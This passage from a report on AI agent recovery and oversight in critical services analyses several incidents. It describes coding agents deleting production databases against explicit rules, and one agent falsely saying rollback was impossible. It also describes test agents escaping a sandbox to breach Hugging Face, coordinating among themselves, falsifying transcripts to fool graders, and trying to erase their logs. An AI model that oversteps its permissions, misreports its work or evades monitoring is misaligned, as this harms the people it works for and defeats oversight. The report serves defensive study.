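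The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the incident. Staging the update over several days did not help, probably because the orders that used the new function did not begin until August 1. The hospital equivalent would be installing version 3.5 ward by ward during a week when no ward needed a firewall change.

Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The hospital's engineers should first stop the agent, then find out which version each copy is running. They can restore the complete earlier version on one copy and test it with current requests before they change the others.

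### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse an update that had passed its trial. The update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release and withdrawal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
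| Friday, April 25 | It completes the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | It concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It initially assessed that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

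One of those changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's trials also use such ratings to judge a new model, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in those trials. The hospital would repeat this mistake if it trained its agent to close fault reports quickly and then used that speed to decide whether to give the agent more authority.

The change to the instructions is a useful precedent because it reduced the harm a day before the full return to the earlier version began. For an agent with access to firewalls, withdrawing its permissions would be the faster and safer equivalent. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the trial's results look good.

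### When the earlier model is no longer available

OpenAI could return to its previous model because it still had that model and the computers to run it. Most operators rent their models, so the supplier decides how long a known-good version stays available.

Suppliers normally give notice before retiring models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on November 30 it withdrew the model, after which requests failed. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models but may give only two weeks for previews, and it may act faster for safety or compliance reasons. It set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5. A hospital that still listed either model as its fallback and had not tracked these dates would discover the problem only when it tried to switch.

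Other parts of a version can also disappear. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tools. An operator that kept its agent's instructions and tests only there would lose both that day. The hospital should keep its own copy of everything except the rented model.

A suspension can come without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic disabled the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government was concerned about a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other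 public models could also find. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary had confirmed the end of the restrictions. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety classifier, a program that screens requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and Anthropic's service sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the hospital agent used Fable 5 to patch servers, Opus 4.8 might now choose some of its steps. The hospital would have to treat this as a new version and test the agent again before relying on it, even though the model's name had not changed.

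The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so an agent with a tested configuration for Opus 4.8 could have continued that evening. A fallback from another supplier would also keep the agent running if a dispute shut down all of one company's models. The hospital can avoid depending on a supplier's service by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, but it then has to provide the hardware and security. For urgent repairs, the hospital needs a fallback that uses no model, such as a few tested scripts and an engineer who knows the network.

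### Running a recovery drill

A backup, a stop procedure and an earlier version may each work in a separate test and still fail together. The repair software might need a password that the stop procedure has just revoked, for example. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A drill does this by injecting a fault, which means causing one deliberately under controlled conditions. At the hospital it could run as follows:

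1. The person in charge of the drill builds a copy of the ward network, stores a reference copy of its data and writes down what will count as success. That might be an alarm within 2 minutes, a stop within 7, and every change repaired or listed as unresolved within an hour.
2. She swaps two gateways in the device list, so that the agent edits the wrong ward's firewall. Simulated staff continue to enter valid records.
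3. The duty officer, who does not know which fault to expect, responds with her usual tools. A separate clock records the times of the first wrong action, the alarm, the decision and the last action to take effect.
4. The engineers restore the data from a real backup and return the agent to its earlier version.
5. Someone who took no part in the repair compares the result with the reference copy and the log of valid records, tests the connections and checks for work still waiting to run.

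The copy used for a drill has to resemble the real system closely. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second in each of two systems. The average task took about 1.05 seconds longer in a small demonstration with two agents, and about 48 seconds longer in ChatDev, where several agents write software together. Some of that gap could be ordinary variation between runs, but a drill on a simplified agent could badly underestimate the effects of a fault.

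Researchers have begun to test agents by injecting faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first to systematically apply chaos engineering to such agents. The practice grew out of Netflix deliberately breaking parts of its own service. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several more projects, including one that alters the model's responses and another that corrupts messages between agents.

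Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, comes closest to measuring recovery itself. Xu interrupted an agent's software at chosen points, for instance just after an action had changed a database but before the agent recorded it. A separate record at the database showed what had really happened. The full system kept a lasting log of its actions, prevented duplicates, and checked the database after a crash. Xu then removed these protections in turn:

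| Measure | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actions repeated after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler systems |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the action log and related controls |
| Actions whose outcome stayed unclear after a crash | Not given for this comparison | 100 of 100 without the check of the database |

Without the database check, no action ran twice, but the software could not confirm whether its action had gone through. An idempotency key would therefore stop the hospital from ordering a second valve, but staff would not know whether the first order had gone through. The protections also slowed the system. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the least protected one. When Xu made the full version's evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved.

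Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its tests used a small database on one machine. The tests covered only recovery from interruptions, and no person had to notice that an agent was doing the wrong thing, decide to stop it and repair the damage. No hospital, grid operator or armed force appears to have published success rates for AI agent drills that include all three steps.

### How many successful drills are enough

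Suppose recovery fails with probability *p* in each drill, and the drills are independent. The chance that *n* drills in a row succeed is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Completing 59 recovery drills without a failure supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 straight successes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Ten straight successes support only a rate below about 26%.

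These figures assume that no drill fails. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 drills to support a failure rate below 5%. If the engineers change the system to fix whatever failed, they should start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

Drills that resemble each other support less. Suppose the hospital runs 60 successful drills, made up of 12 repeats of each of five faults. If all the repeats of a fault always turn out the same way, the hospital has learned five things instead of 60, and the supported limit rises from about 5% to 45%. For cases in between, a rough correction is:

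effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of repeats of each fault, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 60 drills give about as much information as nine independent drills, and the limit is about 28%.

Xu's 300 recoveries have the same weakness. As independent trials, they would support an upper limit of just under 1% on the failure rate. But across the whole study, Xu reused 96 recorded model responses, which contained only 42 distinct actions. If repeats of an action always had the same result, the recoveries would amount to at most 42 independent trials, which would support an upper limit no lower than about 7%. Xu recognises the problem, grouping trials by action in a supplementary analysis and not treating the matching Windows and Linux results as independent confirmation.

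The hospital can vary its drills by changing the fault, the ward, the time of day and the officer on duty, and have someone outside the network team choose the combination at random. The result still applies only to the kinds of fault on the list. It is weak evidence of how the hospital would handle an attack that nobody thought to include, or a night when the real emergency has also taken down the telephones.

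At one full drill a week, 59 drills would take more than a year and 299 would take nearly six years. Few rented models stay available that long, so the hospital would be testing a new version before it had finished the drills for the old one. It can run the automated parts hundreds of times overnight on a copy of the network and save the staff's time for fewer, varied drills. But it will probably never run enough drills with staff to show that the human part of recovery fails less than 1% of the time, so it should not give the agent any task that would be acceptable only at such a rate.

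## What recent incidents show about detection and recovery

No one has published results from full drills, so real incidents are the closest available test of detection, stopping and repair together. Six cases from July 2025 to September 2026 allow a rough comparison. In three, an agent deleted data or took an action it could not reverse. In the other three, agents run by AI laboratories got into systems the laboratories did not own.

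The delays below run from the agent's first action against the affected system. Hugging Face has two rows because the victim and the agents' operator found out separately.

| Case | First wrong action | Who noticed | Delay to detection | Delay to disclosure | What stopped it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | July 2025 | The user | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing; the deletion had finished | The database, by rollback |
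| PocketOS database | April 24, 2026 | The company's founder | Under 10 minutes | Under 10 minutes | Nothing; the deletion took 9 seconds | The database, after about two days; accounts differ on whether all of it |
| Australian gym booking | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing the agent could restore |
| Hugging Face, the victim | July 11, 2026 | Its monitoring software | Under 3 days | 5 days | Hugging Face cut off access; many agents had already ended | Clean servers and new credentials, but not the secrecy of copied data |
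| Hugging Face, seen from OpenAI | July 11, 2026 | OpenAI's staff, following up an alarm about something else | 9 days | 10 days | The attack was already over | See the row above |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | Unknown | 44 to 74 days | 84 days, to the government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's cases | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Unknown | Unknown |

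People notice a deletion quickly because a service stops working. Unauthorised access can leave everything working, and in these cases it took days or months to find. Similarly, a nurse in the hospital will ring if the infusion pumps lose their connection because the agent closed a port, but not if the agent opened a port to the visitors' network.

### Deleted databases at PocketOS and Replit

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its live database. The programming agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to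 manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data and also the backups, which the hosting company, Railway, stored in the same place.

The deletion took a single action, so no alarm could have helped. An approval gate before the deletion, a key limited to its purpose, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have helped, but PocketOS had none of them. Cursor's standing rules and the project's own written rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, but it ran one anyway.

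According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway also had a safeguard. It already delayed deletions that people requested through its dashboard or command-line program, but not those made through the older interface the agent used. An operator who tests a safeguard by hand can therefore see it work even though it doesn't apply to her agent.

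Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Because the backup was old, recent customers were also missing from the restored database, although the payment system kept billing them.

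According to The Deep Dive, Railway's chief executive recovered the data from disaster backups in under an hour on Sunday evening. Nearly all of the two-day delay was spent finding out that a restore was possible and getting the right person to do it.

Accounts disagree about how much data was recovered. The Deep Dive says a three-month gap remained. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full", and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both say the data is back. A full recovery seems more likely, because Crane had been publicly attacking Railway and had no reason to flatter it. The gap may be what remained after his own restore on the Saturday. Still, reports that the data was restored do not necessarily mean that anyone compared every booking with the payment records.

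The two companies also disagree about the cause. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and reproduces the same deletion request, so the action itself is not in dispute. He presents the incident as part of a new reality in which people hand control of everything to AI agents, while Crane puts most of the blame on Railway's design. Both can be right, since the deletion happened only because the agent guessed and Railway's service carried out the resulting request.

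Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, during which they can be completely undone. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose founder noticed the deletion at once, but a company that closes for the weekend might notice too late. A deletion at 4 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return on Monday.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is better treated as a lead to investigate, like any other written reasoning, than as the confession Crane takes it for. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the request that reached Railway, which shows only what the agent deleted.

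In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying it out, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that rollback was impossible. He might have lost the data if he had believed it, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered the database from a snapshot. Replit also lacked an enforced separation between test data and live data, which it began to introduce afterwards.

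Lemkin's and Crane's data were both recoverable, but the agent wrongly told Lemkin that his wasn't, and the supplier's staff initially gave Crane no answer. The hospital's duty officer shouldn't have to ask an agent or a supplier in the middle of an emergency. She needs a list of what can be restored, how far back and by whom, with every entry already tested.

The Australian gym-booking case of August 2026 is the smallest of the six. The agent could not reverse its action, but the action may still have been reversible by other means, because an agent can only use the tools its operator has given it. The hospital agent, for example, may be unable to cancel an order after an hour even though a phone call to the supplier would still cancel it the next morning.

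### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran them in a sandbox with several of its usual safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. The agents got out of the sandbox and, from July 11 to 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the tasks.

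The incident report from OpenAI lists several occasions on which the company could have stopped this earlier:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
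- On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its contents, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a replacement.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests. The next day, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The software raised a correct alarm in June, two weeks before the break-in. Almost all of the delay was therefore t_decide in the exposure formula.

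The on-call staff's choice was harder to avoid than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that set off alarms, so a responder who traces an alarm to the test has what looks like an innocent explanation. The incident response leads also didn't realise how important the message board was. The hospital could make the same mistake during planned maintenance, when everyone expects odd firewall changes and could dismiss one that is a real problem.

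Restoring the systems outside an agent is different from returning the agent to a known-good version, and OpenAI's July 5 repair did only the first. OpenAI fixed the server and blocked the routes the agents had used, but left the agents as they were. It then gave similar agents the same tasks, and these agents found another route within about two days of the new server coming online.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to research runs. It says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this judgement was made in hindsight, about a monitor tuned after the event. Even if that is right, a page is useful only if someone acts on it, and the responders on June 27 had already received one.

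### How the victim detected it and recovered

Hugging Face did better with less information. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and published the disclosure on July 16.

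The intrusion was busiest on Saturday, July 11, which accounted for 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that weekend cover had been the weak point, though the company doesn't say so.

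The attack was also slower than the phrase "machine speed" implies. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which runs from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, Coordinated Universal Time. The 17,600 actions recovered from those 108 hours average fewer than three a minute, and even Saturday's average was only about five. The true rate was higher, because Hugging Face could not recover every action. For comparison, the hospital agent takes 20 a minute on an ordinary shift. The attackers were hard to deal with because they kept going all weekend.

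Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the exposed credentials and checked that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes, but these steps could not make the copied data secret again. OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes a statement that they had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tasks.

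The July 16 disclosure was much vaguer than this. It mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and noted that the assessment was still going on. According to OpenAI's report almost six weeks later, agents had run code on 41 production machines. I do not consider this a contradiction, because a victim that waits until it knows everything leaves its customers exposed.

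When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' log with commercial AI models, the suppliers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The hospital would face the same problem after an intrusion, so it should have a tested model on its own hardware beforehand. This would also keep patient data and passwords inside the building.

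### How OpenAI found out

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in it had read about had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later, an alarm that at first seemed unrelated went off about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among the files that agents had left in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Its records therefore held a clue that pointed to OpenAI, although it had said in its July 16 disclosure that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

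OpenAI's timeline for July 19 also shows how long a stop can take after a correct alarm:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them for the monitoring tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |

The stop came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm, and the worst of the damage to OpenAI's systems occurred in that time. An agent working at the hospital agent's rate of 20 actions a minute would take 6,680 actions over the same period.

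OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify someone within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging the activity. If the people paged can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. On July 19, this would have meant a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. The rule is sensible mainly because it makes pausing the default when doubt remains. An hour is still far too long for a hospital ward. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt tests across the whole company, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers the page, neither of which it had in July.

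Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another copy still in use. To stop a model everywhere, an operator needs a complete list of the copies in use.

The earlier clean-up missed key material that the previous agents had left in a shared store. On July 19, agents running a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access. After an intrusion by agents, engineers therefore need to look for anything the next agent could use, as well as for the agents themselves. In the hospital example, the equivalent is a false note in the agent's memory, which would remain after engineers restored the firewall rules.

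### What METR found in the agents' records

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examine the agents' records. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

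Monitoring each agent separately would have missed much of this, because one agent leaving an odd file on a software server is only a minor breach of the rules. The organised attack, in which hundreds of agents divided up work, lent each other tools and recruited newcomers, was visible only to somebody who looked at the shared server. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for that server, which made them harder to tell apart. Agents chose their own names on the message board, and the investigators at first took one of these, "PHASEONE", for a stage in a project. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent and a leading organiser.

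The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring software would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task honestly, so they tried to falsify them. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out larger ones they had missed.

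OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR describes a transcript in which the agent appears to run a command that should print one word, and the recorded output shows a different word. The two organizations may have examined different runs, or different records of the same run. For the transcripts that METR examined, its concrete example is better evidence than OpenAI's general statement.

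The agents did not alter their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't think anyone would check it, and it is full of open discussion about cheating. The reasoning therefore revealed more than the list of actions, the opposite of what the usual advice assumes. Operators shouldn't rely on this, because agents that expected people to read their reasoning might have written less.

Another weakness concerns rollback. Some agents tried to force a reset of their sandbox because it would also have rolled back the transcript, erasing recent entries. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. The design was still at fault, since restoring an agent's working state should never roll back its audit log.

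The investigation also shows that a complete log can be difficult and expensive to read. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for most of the reading, and the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit. The automated search ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and missed some tampering that the investigators later found by other means. A hospital couldn't afford to do this after every incident, which is a practical reason to keep short structured entries that an ordinary program can search.

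METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This was the right way to contain the model, but it also meant that nobody could rerun it from the moment before it went wrong. Operators can reduce this conflict between containment and investigation by preparing an isolated machine for such tests in advance.

A large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same time around the start of July 12, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. Activity at Hugging Face then dropped sharply, and Hugging Face ended what was left of the attack by cutting off access on July 13. It is unknown how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

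### Access that came to light months later

An AI laboratory's agent gained access to a Medicare portal on June 18, 2026. The laboratory learned of it in August and told the government on September 10. Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, and notifying the government took another 10 to 40. Any live monitoring either failed or did not cover this activity. It is unknown whether the laboratory found out by reviewing old logs or through an outside tip.

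These delays can make repair harder because records expire. If the hospital keeps detailed traffic records for 30 days but learns of an intrusion after 44, it can no longer check what the intruder read. It has to keep records for longer than the longest detection delay it plans for, and it also needs snapshots from before the fault.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The barrier between the tests and the real world evidently failed. The cases date back to April and became public on July 30, so the first organisation affected may have waited three to four months for a public explanation. It is unknown how soon Anthropic noticed the breaches or whether it warned the organisations privately before July 30, so the delay is weak evidence about the quality of its monitoring.

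Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary mistake, and the hospital could make it in a recovery drill. If the copy of the ward network still has one working connection to the real network, the agent's deliberate fault becomes a fault in the real network. Whoever runs the drill should try to reach the real firewalls from inside the copy before switching the agent on.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

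Six cases can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same months.

This sample of incidents also makes safeguards look worse than they are, because safeguards that work rarely produce a public incident. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, but an owner who had quietly restored a good backup would have had nothing to post about. Near misses are largely absent for the same reason. If an approval gate blocks a dangerous reboot, the ward carries on as normal and the press has nothing to cover.

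The detection times have the opposite bias because they exclude intrusions that nobody has detected yet. Suppose ten intrusions happen on the same day, and the victims find five after a week and the other five after a year. A count after six months would include only the first five, with an average delay of 7 days, while the true average is 186 days. The Medicare case would have been missing from the table until August.

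Several of the cases arose in tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour, which limits how far they apply to agents in ordinary service. The Hugging Face agents had reduced safeguards and were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after the incident. Agents can also face impossible tasks in ordinary service. For example, a nurse may ask the hospital agent to reconnect a pump whose cable has come out, and the agent needs a simple way to report that it can't.

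Most of the evidence comes from people with something at stake. Crane had consulted lawyers, and Railway had customers to reassure. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which excluded the company's own response, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting. As The Decoder reports, METR has called for independent investigations that would trace an agent's misbehaviour to its training and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

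None of the six incidents happened on a hospital ward, a power grid or a military network. The longest known recovery, at PocketOS, took about two days, during which people queued for rental cars.

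## Rules and operating practice in civilian critical services

Governments have published much advice but few binding rules on recording, stopping and reversing AI agents' actions. The broadest law, the EU's AI Act, will not impose most of its relevant duties before December 2027. For now, the safeguards around an agent in a hospital or power company depend mainly on the operator, its suppliers and older rules written for other machines.

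### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published their guidance on agents in May 2026. It covers all the main capabilities, though in very different depth:

- Developers should build in comprehensive logging by default, with one audit log for all exchanges between agents and a record of tool use that people can read.
- Operators should monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. They should also compare its current goals with an approved baseline before it acts.
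- A person should approve high-impact actions in advance. The examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
- Developers should keep earlier versions and provide a way to return to known-good behaviour when an agent becomes unpredictable.
- Operators should be able to audit and reverse an agent's work after a task has run.

The advice on logging and access is detailed enough for an engineer to follow, but the advice on rollback is much less detailed. It doesn't explain how to return to an earlier version after a supplier has retired the model, or how to reverse work that other people have since relied on.

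One of the agencies' scenarios shows why a log needs to record more than who acted. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. To find the attack, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read and which tool supplied it.

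For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in how parts of a system interact. If the hospital agent edited the wrong ward's firewall, investigators would ask why one wrong entry in the device list could affect a live firewall without any check, as well as who made the entry.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Yet they open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities.

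These statements can both hold. An agent that drafts the inspection schedule for a power station supports critical work, but an engineer can correct a bad schedule before anyone follows it. However, the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every operator followed the first recommendation. They appear to expect many operators to exceed the limit and to want safeguards in place when they do.

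The hospital agent clearly goes beyond the advice. Ordering a standard valve is probably low-risk, but changing a ward's firewall or rebooting the patient-monitoring server is not. Even reading fault reports may count as sensitive, because a report can name a patient. To follow the advice, the hospital could let the agent diagnose faults and draft repairs while engineers carry them out, but it would lose much of the agent's speed.

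An understaffed hospital might object that leaving servers unpatched is dangerous too. The agencies don't weigh that danger against the risks of using an agent, but they suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping tasks of little value. They argue for caution partly because gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

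That is a good reason to start with low-risk tasks, but not to limit the agent to them permanently. A staged release like the one planned for version 3.5 would let the hospital expand the agent's work as it gathers its own evidence.

### Australia's standard for government agencies

Australia has given its public bodies more specific instructions. On June 4, 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the government's adviser on digital services, announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do.

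DTA's *Agentic AI addendum statements* require agencies to design fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks, redundant checks and alerts. Agencies must make these fail-safes auditable, set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and link each switch to an operational control. The DTA criteria for the whole life of a system also require agencies to name a person who is accountable for each agent's decisions, and to make it possible for someone to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

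Continuous monitoring is also a "must". In the DTA monitoring criteria, a "control tower" (a central system that shows which agents are running and keeps audit trails) is only a "should". Rules for auditing and purging an agent's memory are also only a "should", although a false note in memory can remain after everything else has been repaired.

The word "must" overstates the standard's legal force, because the standard is best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply". Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law* explains that the original standard has 148 criteria, that the required ones draw on existing law and policy, and that the explanatory notes are not mandatory. When that standard came out, IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reported that the government "encouraged" agencies to begin using it. The addendum is therefore closer to firm internal policy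 than to legislation, and it does not bind private hospitals or power companies.

It also leaves "rollback" undefined. An agency could restore the agent's working state after an error and call this an automatic rollback, even if forty firewall rules were still open. The original standard also emphasised planning for reversal, advising agencies to support their systems with continuity plans and rollback, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*.

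The instructions for shutting down an agent have a larger gap. DTA's overview describes kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning as ways to halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. But the detailed criterion covers only ending the agent's processes, decommissioning its memory, and removing or repurposing its tools, logs and other resources, with no step for restoring anything. An agency should copy the logs somewhere safe before removing them, because they contain evidence it needs to repair the agent's effects.

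### A person and a fallback in industrial control

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries. The principles are for operators of operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as water pumps, turbines and traffic lights.

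The hospital's ventilation is a good example. In an isolation room, fans keep the air pressure below that of the corridor so that infected air doesn't flow out. If the hospital wanted an AI system to help run the fans, it could apply the principles as follows:

1. The fan controllers push their readings out to the AI system, which has no standing access to the control network.
2. The AI system recommends a change, and an engineer reviews it through the hospital's usual process for changes.
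3. Software logs each input and output, with the time and an identity for the AI system that nobody could confuse with a person's or an ordinary machine's.
4. The hospital records a known good state and sets safe limits. If the pressure or the AI system's performance falls outside them, the old controller takes over, or an engineer runs the fans by hand.

With this design, the AI system cannot act by itself, so it is not an agent in the full sense. CISA advises operators to limit active control where no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them, but it does not rule out active control. Safety limits and readings from other sensors can add points for a person to step in where AI changes the control logic.

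The hospital's network agent also needs a fallback that uses no AI model, and the engineers who provide it need practice. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. A fallback that nobody has used for two years may fail when it is needed.

A safe fallback doesn't reverse harm done before it takes over. If the isolation room had the wrong pressure for ten minutes, restoring the old controller would not recover the air that had already reached the corridor.

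### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A hospital that built an agent on a rented model for its own use could be both. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

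The six articles that matter most for recording, stopping and reporting concern only high-risk systems:

| Article | Who bears the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | A person can oversee the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
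| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and normally keep logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

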